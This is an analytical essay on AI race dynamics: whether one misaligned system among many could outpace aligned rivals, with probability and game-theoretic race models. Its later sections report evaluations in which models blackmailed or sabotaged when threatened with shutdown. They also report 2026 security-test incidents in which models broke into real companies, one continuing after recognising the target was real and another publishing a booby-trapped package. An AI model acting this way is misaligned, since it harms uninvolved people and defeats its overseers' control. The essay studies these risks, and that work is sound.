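# AI Race Dynamics and the Claim That One Misaligned System Could Outpace Its Aligned Rivals

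## The claim and the steps it depends on

Many organisations are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Race dynamics are the ways this competition changes how fast they move and how much care they take. One argument is that if many developers build very capable AI systems, at least one system will probably end up with aims its makers did not want. That system could then outpace or defeat the well-behaved systems around it, and people would lose control of what happens next. On this argument, it would make little difference if most developers were careful, because a single careless one would determine the outcome.

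The conclusion needs several separate things to be true, and evidence for one of them often does nothing for the others.

### Basic terms

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in an interview that an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do, and misaligned if it is not. Because developers compete, "we" here means the people responsible for the system, so a misaligned system is one that pursues aims those people do not want. The definition does not cover how well a system does what it tries to do, so an aligned system can still make terrible mistakes. The claim concerns only systems capable enough to matter at scale, which excludes a chatbot that flatters its users, even if its aims could be called misaligned.

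Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a narrower test than Christiano's. It applies to systems that beat the best humans at some task that confers power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for them. Such a system is misaligned if it would seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually meets. A system with flawed aims therefore passes if it never meets a situation in which seizing power would serve those aims. Fewer systems count as misaligned on this test, so an estimate of how common they are is hard to interpret without knowing which test it uses.

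A misaligned system can appear to work well. Christiano compares it to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews but still does plenty of useful work. A manager who catches the employee cheating can stop that kind of cheating by lengthening the review period, but the employee's motive stays the same. A developer could therefore sell a misaligned system for years in good faith.

A frontier developer is an organisation whose best system is at or near the highest capability of the day. International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*, published the week of Anthropic's stock-market debut in late 2026, lists Anthropic's main competitors as OpenAI, Google, xAI (now merged with SpaceX), Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI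 Models* (2026). The Arabic-language Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) places another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, alongside the three American ones.

There are more AI systems than developers. In *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 major models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released that year. But models from one company may share methods and flaws, so the 44 are not independent chances for something to go wrong.

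A unipolar world has one dominant AI system, and a multipolar world has several of comparable power. A mixed world is a multipolar world in which some systems are aligned and others are not. The claim is that a mixed world does not last. People can lose control in a multipolar world as well as a unipolar one. Carlsmith makes this point by comparison with chimpanzees, which are powerless even though no single human or institution rules the Earth.

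### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Among the systems that many developers build, at least one is misaligned.
2. That system leads the field, catches up with the leaders, or can win from behind.
3. The aligned systems neither match it nor stop it.
4. Nobody can undo the result.

All four steps must hold, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier ones have held, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that a misaligned system will appear, a 30% chance that it then reaches a winning position, a 30% chance that its rivals then fail to match or stop it, and a 50% chance that the result is permanent. The product is about 4%. These figures are invented, but they show that someone can be nearly certain that some system will go wrong and still find the whole claim unlikely. Carlsmith multiplies probabilities in the same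 way in a broader six-step argument, which covers takeovers by one system or by many. He estimated a roughly 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2070, and in May 2022 raised that to more than 10%.

The case for expecting at least one misaligned system rests on differences among developers. Carlsmith argues that once some developers can build powerful planning systems, more will be able to, and that they will differ in how much risk they accept, how much they care about profit and how much they trust their own tests. Many may be careful, but some plausibly won't be. He makes an exception if safety is easy enough that all systems are aligned ("homogeneity of alignment").

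A misaligned system would need to do much more than exist to outpace its aligned rivals. Carlsmith suggests that one could pull ahead because effort put into safety does not go into capability, so developers who take more risks may improve their systems faster. On the other side, he notes that responsible developers often have more money and talent. Christiano doubts a more dramatic version, in which one project suddenly leaps ahead of everyone. He expected that once AI systems equal humans at AI research, the next doubling of their productivity would take something like a year rather than a week, and that other groups would have only moderately worse technology. But he cautions that training runs have large economies of scale, which might leave the field to a few very large firms.

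The claim requires aligned systems to fail both to match the misaligned one and to stop it. They could match it by growing as fast and gaining as much influence, and the strategy-stealing assumption is, roughly, that they can do this with equal resources. They could stop it by detecting and containing what it does, even if they matched it in nothing else. Carlsmith expects a world with powerful AI to have much better defences than the world of 2021, some of them run by AI, and he adds that a misaligned system may also have to contend with other misaligned systems. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that an aligned system may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

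The claim depends on the failure being permanent, which is harder to show than to assume. Carlsmith's example of an easy correction is a laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. His hard case is a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Other failures fall between these two, doing real damage and then provoking recalls, new laws or outright bans. The claim holds only if the misaligned system can overcome all of these corrections, for instance by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

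### Three meanings of "outpace"

People who say that a misaligned system would outpace its rivals can mean that it becomes more capable than they are, that it gains a larger share of the world's resources, or that it does decisive harm without ever leading. Which of these they mean matters a great deal, as a hypothetical case shows. Ten developers each run one system, and only the system ranked seventh in capability is misaligned. The leader is four times as capable as the misaligned system on some agreed scale, and the misaligned system holds 4% of the money, computing power and influence that the ten control.

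A misaligned system with a quarter of the leader's capability is two doublings behind. If the leader doubles its capability every twelve months and the misaligned system doubles every six, the misaligned system gains one doubling a year and catches up after two years. If it doubles every ten months, catching up takes ten years. If both grow at the same rate, it never catches up. On the capability reading of the claim, the misaligned system therefore needs a lasting growth advantage that none of the other nine copies. Neglecting safety work might provide one. The forum answer *make it so single misaligned AI could be defeated by other AIs* proposes another source: a system with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to build stronger successors that share them, while a system with complicated values, as human values probably are, has reason to go slowly to avoid losing them.

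A misaligned system could gain a larger share of resources without being the best system. It might reinvest everything it earns while the aligned systems spend part of their earnings on what people want now. Say its holdings grow by 30% a year and everyone else's by 20%. Starting from 4% of the total, it would need about forty years to reach half. That is a long time for its rivals to keep spending and for governments to leave its property alone, especially since they could see it growing. A wider gap in growth rates would shorten this period, but the misaligned system would still have to keep what it gains.

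The system could do decisive harm while staying in seventh place forever. Suppose that the top eight of ten systems are all capable enough to design a catastrophic pathogen. The ranking then matters much less than whether the other nine discover the plan in time or blunt its effects. That depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. This reading of the claim doesn't require the system to grow, but it does require the harm to serve the system's aims, or at least not ruin them. A system that still relies on people to run its power stations and chip factories has a reason to wait.

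| Reading | What the misaligned system needs | What the other nine must fail to do | What makes the result permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable | Faster improvement, for long enough | Copy its methods or slow it down | A lead that lets it dominate all others |
| Larger share of resources | Higher returns on what it holds | Reinvest as much, or restrict its holdings | Control of enough resources to resist any reversal |
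| Decisive harm without leading | The ability to do one catastrophic thing | Detect the attack, block it or recover from it | Extinction, or a collapse without recovery |

The same evidence can therefore matter a lot under one reading and hardly at all under another. A wide and stable gap between the leading developers and the rest makes it less likely that a straggler becomes the most capable system, but it is almost no evidence about whether a straggler could release a pathogen. Cheap and effective vaccines would help against the pathogen but not against a system that quietly accumulates wealth. Each of the three readings also describes a different route to disaster, so a low probability for one does not refute the claim.

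### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

In a recent version of the argument, Rendall and colleagues apply the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious of many independent actors to decide what happens to everyone. They conclude that a single developer's failure to align a superintelligent system could be catastrophic, and cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several led by people who dismissed safety concerns. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly argues that even if we knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it is not clear how we would prevent others from building rogue AI. The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist. He called an AI takeover extremely unlikely because it would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once and no regard for safety,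 though he tagged the Facebook post in which he said this, reproduced by Luke Muehlhauser, as not really serious.

LeCun's remark is fair for a typical developer, but it is weaker against the claim, which concerns the worst of many developers. He also argues that the "good guys" could use more powerful defensive AI against those who misuse the technology. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* describes this idea as having some promise and lists what it would require. Someone has to learn how to align the defensive system reliably, and that system has to keep a strong advantage over every unaligned one, even if attack is easier than defence and even if alignment reduces its performance somewhat (the alignment tax).

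People also disagree about how many AI developers there should be. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* reports that LeCun does not want a few companies on the American West Coast to control AI. More developers would make power less concentrated but, on the argument above, would also create more chances of a misaligned system. Both effects could be real, and the balance depends largely on whether the extra aligned systems would help defend against misaligned ones.

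Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, go further and show that competition can help even when every system is misaligned. In their model, one person deals with several AI agents, each with somewhat different goals from hers. The result requires her goals to lie approximately within the "convex hull" of the agents' goals, meaning that some weighted average of their goals comes close to hers. If one travel agent's system favours expensive hotels and another's favours cheap ones, a customer who wants something in between satisfies the condition. The condition gets easier to meet as more varied models appear. In the paper's simulations, competition reliably improved the user's results when the condition held, but not always when it failed.

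This is a good reason not to assume that every extra developer adds danger. But the simulated agents compete to be the one the user selects, and the claim is about a system that can take what it wants without winning customers.

### Two different worries

Christiano himself worries mainly about a flaw that all AI systems share, rather than about one bad system. He imagines a world where machines do almost all the important thinking, as if every human had ten bad employees. People check on AI systems by asking other AI systems, which have the same flaw, and at some point the systems all fail together. That world has no aligned rivals for a misaligned system to outpace. The remedies also differ, because cutting the number of developers from ten to three lowers the chance that one of them makes an unusual mistake but does nothing about a mistake that all of them make.

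Misuse is a separate case, in which the system does what the people responsible for it want, and what they want is the problem. Rendall and colleagues mention malevolent and careless developers together, and the two may look alike to their victims. A defence against engineered pathogens would work against either. Better alignment techniques would help the careless developer avoid a disaster, but they would give the malevolent one a more obedient tool.

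## The chance that at least one of many systems is misaligned

The argument's first premise is that when many developers build AI systems, at least one system will be misaligned. With enough systems, this can be nearly certain even if each is very likely to be aligned, provided that their chances of misalignment are independent. It is much less certain if the systems tend to be aligned or misaligned together.

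### Independent systems and a common cause

Let p be the chance that any one system is misaligned, and n the number of systems. Suppose the systems are independent, so that finding out about one tells us nothing about the rest. Each is aligned with probability 1 − p, and all n are aligned with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is misaligned is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5%, ten systems give 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A hundred systems give 99.4%.

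In practice, p would differ among developers. Suppose nine careful developers each have a 1% chance of producing a misaligned system, and a tenth, careless one has a 30% chance. The chance of at least one failure is 36%. That chance drops below 9% if the careless developer leaves the field, but only to 30% if the nine careful ones leave instead. Competition could also raise p for everyone by leaving less time for safety work.

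Independence is the doubtful assumption here. Developers read the same research and train on much of the same text, so one bad method could spoil all their systems. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that with probability c all the systems share one fate, which is misalignment with probability p, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance that at least one is misaligned becomes:

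cp + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p)^n)

With c = 0.8, p = 5% and n = 10, the chance that at least one system is misaligned is 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 12%. The table gives results for other values of c, with p still at 5%.

| Chance of a shared fate (c) | At least one of ten misaligned | All ten misaligned | Mixed world, ten systems | Mixed world, a hundred systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 40% | 99% |
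| 0.5 | 23% | 2.5% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

A misaligned system can only outpace aligned rivals in a mixed world, where some systems are aligned and others are not. Worlds in which every system is misaligned therefore don't support the claim. At c = 0.8, they make up a third of the 12%, which leaves only an 8% chance of a mixed world. More systems would raise that chance, but never above 1 − c, or 20%. The same correlation makes it far more likely than it would be with independent failures that all ten systems are misaligned and people have no aligned system to turn to. Someone who rejects the claim because AI systems are all alike therefore still faces Christiano's worry about a flaw they all share.

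A common cause can also leave some systems aligned and others misaligned. For example, alignment might turn out to be easy for all developers or hard for all of them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is easy, in which case each system has an independent 1% chance of being misaligned. In the other 10% of cases it is hard, and that chance rises to 41%. Each system's overall chance of being misaligned is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of ten is misaligned is 19%. In nearly all of those cases at least one other system is aligned, because some developers almost always succeed even when alignment is hard. The claim is therefore a good deal more likely to hold if developers face the same difficulty than if their systems all have the same flaw.

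### What to count

The number of systems, n, depends on what counts as a separate system. Copies of one model should count once, because they share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour. If one copy has bad aims, they all do. Copies still matter on Carlsmith's test, which depends on the situations a system actually meets. A million copies meet far more situations than one, which raises p, the chance that the model is misaligned, but does not change n.

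Versions of a model that different companies have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own data, are harder to classify. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Such training can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers identified the five network components most strongly linked to the misbehaviour in each version, and three of the five were the same in all versions. Replacing the output of the five components with the original model's cut the rate of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance version and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one.

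Versions of one model can therefore go wrong through partly the same mechanisms, and counting each version as independent would make n too large. But all three versions were trained on harmful data, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuned versions fail together.

Counting developers gives a much smaller number than counting models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of frontier-model use with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. About a dozen providers share the market, and the index is roughly 1,150, about what it would be for nine equal firms. The index measures customer use, however, and a developer with hardly any customers can still build a dangerous system.

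The number of systems that count, n, also depends on what "outpace" means. If it means becoming the most capable system, only systems close enough to the frontier to catch up should count, which excludes many developers and might leave a handful. If it means doing decisive harm without leading, every system above some dangerous level of capability counts, including any open-weight models that reach it. Anyone can download these models, though they tend to trail the leaders. The number of systems above a fixed level grows as the technology spreads, so n may become very large under the second meaning even if it stays small under the first.

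### The unilateralist's curse

The formula treats misalignment as an accident that happens to some systems, and leaves out the bias in developers' decisions about whether to build and release them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this bias, the unilateralist's curse, in a 2016 paper, and Rendall and colleagues apply it to AI. It arises when several well-meaning actors each judge whether an action would do more good than harm, and any of them can take it alone. The action happens if even one judges it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic actor.

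Suppose that releasing a certain kind of system would be harmful, with a value of −1 on some scale. Each developer estimates this value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly think the release worthwhile about 16% of the time. With ten developers judging independently, the chance that at least one does so is 82%, even if none of them is reckless or selfish.

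Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that actors in this position should give weight to what the others think, for instance by sharing evidence or following the majority. A developer whose nine competitors have all reviewed a design and refused to release it has good reason to doubt its optimism. In a race, however, the developer may suspect that the nine are about to change their minds.

The curse is weaker when the actors' errors are correlated. If all ten developers rely on the same safety test, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance of a release moves back towards 16%. The opposite problem can also occur when any one actor can block an action, because the most pessimistic actor then decides and good projects may never happen. The curse also concerns only whether somebody releases a dangerous system, and that system would not necessarily defeat all the others.

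### Hubinger's case that systems will be alike

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020, giving five reasons, that advanced AI systems would probably be either all aligned or all misaligned. Carlsmith allowed for this homogeneity of alignment as an exception.

1. Training an advanced system will cost far more than running it. Whoever trains one can afford to run many copies, and will adapt it to new jobs instead of training new systems.
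2. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license that system than to train a rival.
3. Organisations that do compete, such as a government that won't rely on another country's AI, will copy the method that worked, because a failed training run is so expensive.
4. Developers will use the first system to help build later ones, or will build directly on top of it, so its alignment properties will carry over.
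5. Less careful groups will eventually be able to build something equivalent, but by then the leading systems will be far ahead of it.

From this he inferred that a coalition of people and aligned AI is unlikely to lose to misaligned AI, because the two kinds of AI are unlikely to exist at the same time. He also expected very similar systems to cooperate easily. If they were all secretly misaligned, they could wait and turn on people together, so there might be no earlier, smaller betrayal as a warning. Getting the first advanced system right would then be critical, even if AI progress were gradual and many organisations used AI.

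Hubinger predicted that organisations would buy AI systems instead of building them. Most businesses have done so, but several companies at the frontier still train their own models. His point about careless latecomers is a strong argument against one of them building the most capable system, but a much weaker argument against one doing decisive harm with a less capable system.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that similar algorithms don't imply similar alignment. He agreed with Hubinger that systems would probably use similar algorithms, but he expected developers to fine-tune them on very different data for different tasks, and he thought alignment would depend heavily on that fine-tuning. He still expected systems to end up similarly aligned, but because people would work to make all their systems safe. He also pointed out that if people can find and fix problems as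 they go, the first system's alignment need not determine the alignment of later ones.

Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point, because a sufficiently general system can already do all the tasks its owner might want, and fine-tuning just tells it which one to do. He argued that the system either is really trying to do the tasks it receives or has some other goal, and that a little extra training to point it at accounting or chemistry won't change which. Shah asked whether this was true of GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, and if not, what would change. Hubinger answered, roughly, that future systems would be "mesa-optimisers", meaning trained systems that themselves plan towards some fairly coherent goal. Most of their disagreement is about this prediction, which Shah doubted and Hubinger said he was quite uncertain about.

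*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a later paper, gives some support to Shah. It compares open models trained on insecure code with the same models trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became clearly more misaligned in both training runs, but at least six of the twelve models tested showed no such effect. Large language models trained with the same recipe therefore differed in alignment. Those two models were among the largest, though, so the differences might shrink as models grow.

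The models also differ internally. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports attempts to reduce misaligned answers by finding a pattern of internal activity associated with them and subtracting it. In three of four model families, this worked clearly better than subtracting control patterns. Patterns taken from another family also reduced misaligned answers, but in all six of these tests at least one control pattern worked about as well, so there was no good evidence that the families share a pattern. If that holds for more capable models, a fix that works for one developer's model may not work for another's.

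### Whether different developers' models fail alike

There is a lot of evidence that models from different developers make the same mistakes, although most of it concerns factual errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Since frontier models are the most accurate, this is a reason to expect the systems that matter most to be the most alike.

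Comparing models' shared errors with random guessing can overstate how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and measured how similarly each pair produces text by checking how much space a file-compression program could save by compressing the two models' writing together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Choosing models that work differently roughly halved the overlap but did not remove it.

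The correlation is stronger for predictions about the future. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, three forecasters at 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. If misalignment were similarly correlated, counting three developers as three independent chances would be badly wrong.

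Models also tend to write alike, though researchers dispute how much. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and found that answers from different models were on average 71% to 82% similar. Asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this measure. It found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 80%. Pairs in the original data scored that high two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the similarity. However, Jiang and colleagues had not compared the models with people.

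*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with human writers and finds that most pairs of models were more alike than pairs of people. I would still put little weight on any of this evidence when estimating c.

Tieman and Markou found that the models whose open-ended answers were closest in meaning shared about as many exam errors (0.141) as those whose answers were furthest apart (0.139). This suggests that similar writing is a poor guide to whether models have similar aims, since it doesn't even predict whether they make similar exam mistakes.

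Tests of many models for one kind of misbehaviour are more relevant to this question. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from its own laboratory, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and others in simulated company settings where harmful acts would help them reach their goals. Anthropic reported, in an account reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), that models from all these developers sometimes chose acts such as blackmail or helping with corporate espionage. It argued that this consistency suggested a more basic risk than a quirk of one company's methods. It also said it knew of no such case in real use.

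*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a broader test, found large differences between models. It gave ten models from five developers 35 simulated office jobs, 25 times each. In each job, the model came across a threat to itself or its work, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity to do something harmful in response. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of runs, Grok 4.20 in 36.3%, GPT-5.5 in 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%. No two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. When both the threat and the opportunity were removed, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs.

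The two studies are compatible, because nearly every model can misbehave in this way and some do it hundreds of times more often than others. Whether the models count as alike depends on the threshold for calling one misaligned. If the threshold is misbehaving in more than 0.1% of these runs, all ten are misaligned. At 10%, seven are and three aren't, which is a mixed world. At 65%, none are. These rates come from staged scenarios and are weak evidence of what goals a far more capable system would have, but they fit the view that alignment is difficult for every system better than the view that every system will turn out the same.

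Zhang and colleagues also found that smaller models misbehaved more often, with rates of 12.5% for GPT-5.4, 14.3% for its mini version and 18.5% for the smaller nano version. A count of every model on the market would therefore include many that are more likely to misbehave but less able to outpace other systems.

### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed or confirmed that their models had got into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The incidents had a common cause in how Irregular, the outside firm all three companies used, ran the tests, so they may not show that several developers produced misaligned systems at once.

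Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into real systems, which belonged to three organisations that Anthropic had not meant to test. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

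The three Anthropic models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and took passwords and other credentials. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
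- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

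Google's case was similar. In May a Gemini model guessed a password to enter one company's system and used login details from public records to enter two others, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google said the model stopped each time before doing further damage. Meta said its own case involved neither an escape from a secure testing space nor an advanced attack. Irregular said the problem in Google's test had also affected other AI companies, and that it had told them all in late July.

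The companies mostly deny that these were failures of alignment. Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). The company found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google's reason was that its model stopped once it worked out what it was doing.

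This defence is reasonable for a model that honestly took a real company for a fictional one. It doesn't work for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognising that the target was real. The people responsible for it did not want that, so on Christiano's definition its behaviour is some evidence of misalignment. That evidence is weak, because the model was still pursuing its assigned task and had an excuse, however poor, for thinking the attack was allowed. It is weaker still on Carlsmith's test, because nothing suggests that the model was seeking power for itself. Mythos 5 is harder to judge, because it was wrong about where it was, and that mistake happened to let it finish the task.

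The incidents therefore show a shared testing fault and some misaligned behaviour in at least one model. The fault explains why so many developers had trouble at the same time, and it should not count as several independent discoveries of misalignment. The models reacted differently, even within one company, which is more evidence against the idea that they will all be aligned or all be misaligned. But much of this evidence comes from the companies' accounts of their own products. Anthropic was arranging for METR, an independent evaluation group, to review the incidents with access to all the transcripts. Engadget reports that Google did not name the model involved and had not thought the incidents worth disclosing.

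Failures could also become more correlated in future if several developers rely on the same testing firm to decide whether their systems are safe to release. If the firm's tests miss a flaw, the developers may all release systems that have it.

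## Models of how competition changes safety

So far, each system's chance of being misaligned has been treated as fixed, but competition can change it. A developer that fears losing may skip safety work to go faster, and if its rivals reason the same way, they may all take risks that none of them would take alone. Competition can also change who wins, by favouring developers that never cared much about safety. Several researchers have built mathematical models of these effects. The researchers choose most of the numbers, so the models can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, but they do show what has to be true for a race to be dangerous.

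### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

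The value of μ sets how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. If μ is 5, teams can differ by up to five points in capability, while dropping all precautions gains a team only one point. If μ is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions beats any fully careful rival, however capable that rival is.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

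In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The authors thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since the teams are all in the same position, they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε.

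- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it an expected payoff of s, and losing gives it s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth se. The total benefit is εse/μ.
- It would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, by ε. The cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, which gives:

s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, so the risk is 80%. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being careless, while the benefit of a slightly higher score stays the same.

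### What the teams know about each other

In a second version of the model, each team knows its own capability, x, but not the other teams'. The equilibrium safety level is then x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take fewer precautions because they have little chance of winning otherwise. With two teams and e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45, and one with a capability of 0.3 chooses 0.15. The stronger team still wins, since its capability minus its safety level is 0.45, compared with 0.15 for the weaker team.

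In a third version, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader's safety level depends on the gap, Δ, between the two most capable teams. The leader is as careful as it can be without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up has to go just below s − Δ to win, and its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If the runner-up stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses this safety level, again up to a maximum of 1.

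The table gives the risk of disaster that the three versions imply.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

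The race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows more can tell when cutting corners on safety would help it win, either because it is weak or because a rival is close behind. In every version of the model, the risk falls when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more to winning.

More teams usually mean more risk, but the last two rows contain an exception. When teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 3.0% to 1.3% as the number of teams grows from two to five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two. With ten teams, however, the same formula gives a risk of 17%, because the competition is then strong enough that even the best teams take risks.

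Armstrong and his co-authors suggested encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods where skipping precautions gains little.

### Lower safety and the selection of careless developers

Rendall and colleagues, like Carlsmith, expect developers who neglect safety to move faster, and so perhaps to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, the most capable team always wins in equilibrium when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Competition makes that team less careful than it would otherwise be, but doesn't cause a more reckless team to win.

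Competition can select careless developers only if developers differ in how much they care about safety. Armstrong's model excludes this by giving every team the same enmity and the same stake in avoiding disaster, but its scoring rule can still show how strong selection might be. Suppose there are ten teams with capabilities between 0 and 1. Nine take full precautions (s = 1), and the tenth takes slightly fewer (s = 0.8), which in effect adds 0.2 to its capability. The tenth team is certain to win if its capability is above 0.8, which has a 20% chance of happening. It can also win with a lower capability, which adds another 10%. Its total chance of winning is therefore 30%, compared with 10% if it were as careful as the rest.

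The risk of disaster in this example is 6%, the 30% chance that the careless team wins times the 20% chance that its AI fails. If carelessness gave no advantage, the risk would be 2%, so selection has tripled it even though nine of the ten teams are as careful as they can be. If competition instead pushed all ten teams down to 0.8, there would be no selection, and the risk would be 20%.

Selection gets weaker as skill becomes more important. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 5, the careless team would win only 14% of the time. Selection also gets weaker if careful developers have more talent and money, as Carlsmith suggests they often do. If the careless team's capability ranged from 0 to 0.8, while the others' still ranged from 0 to 1, it would win 12.5% of the time, only slightly more than an equal share.

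The two effects support different premises of the argument. Lower safety across all developers makes it more likely that at least one system is misaligned. Selection makes it more likely that the misaligned system is the leading one, a premise that is much harder to establish. The effects also call for different remedies. Trust between developers helps when they all cut corners for fear of each other, but it does little about a developer that would cut corners anyway, so that developer has to be bound by an enforceable rule.

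### When every developer adds to a shared danger

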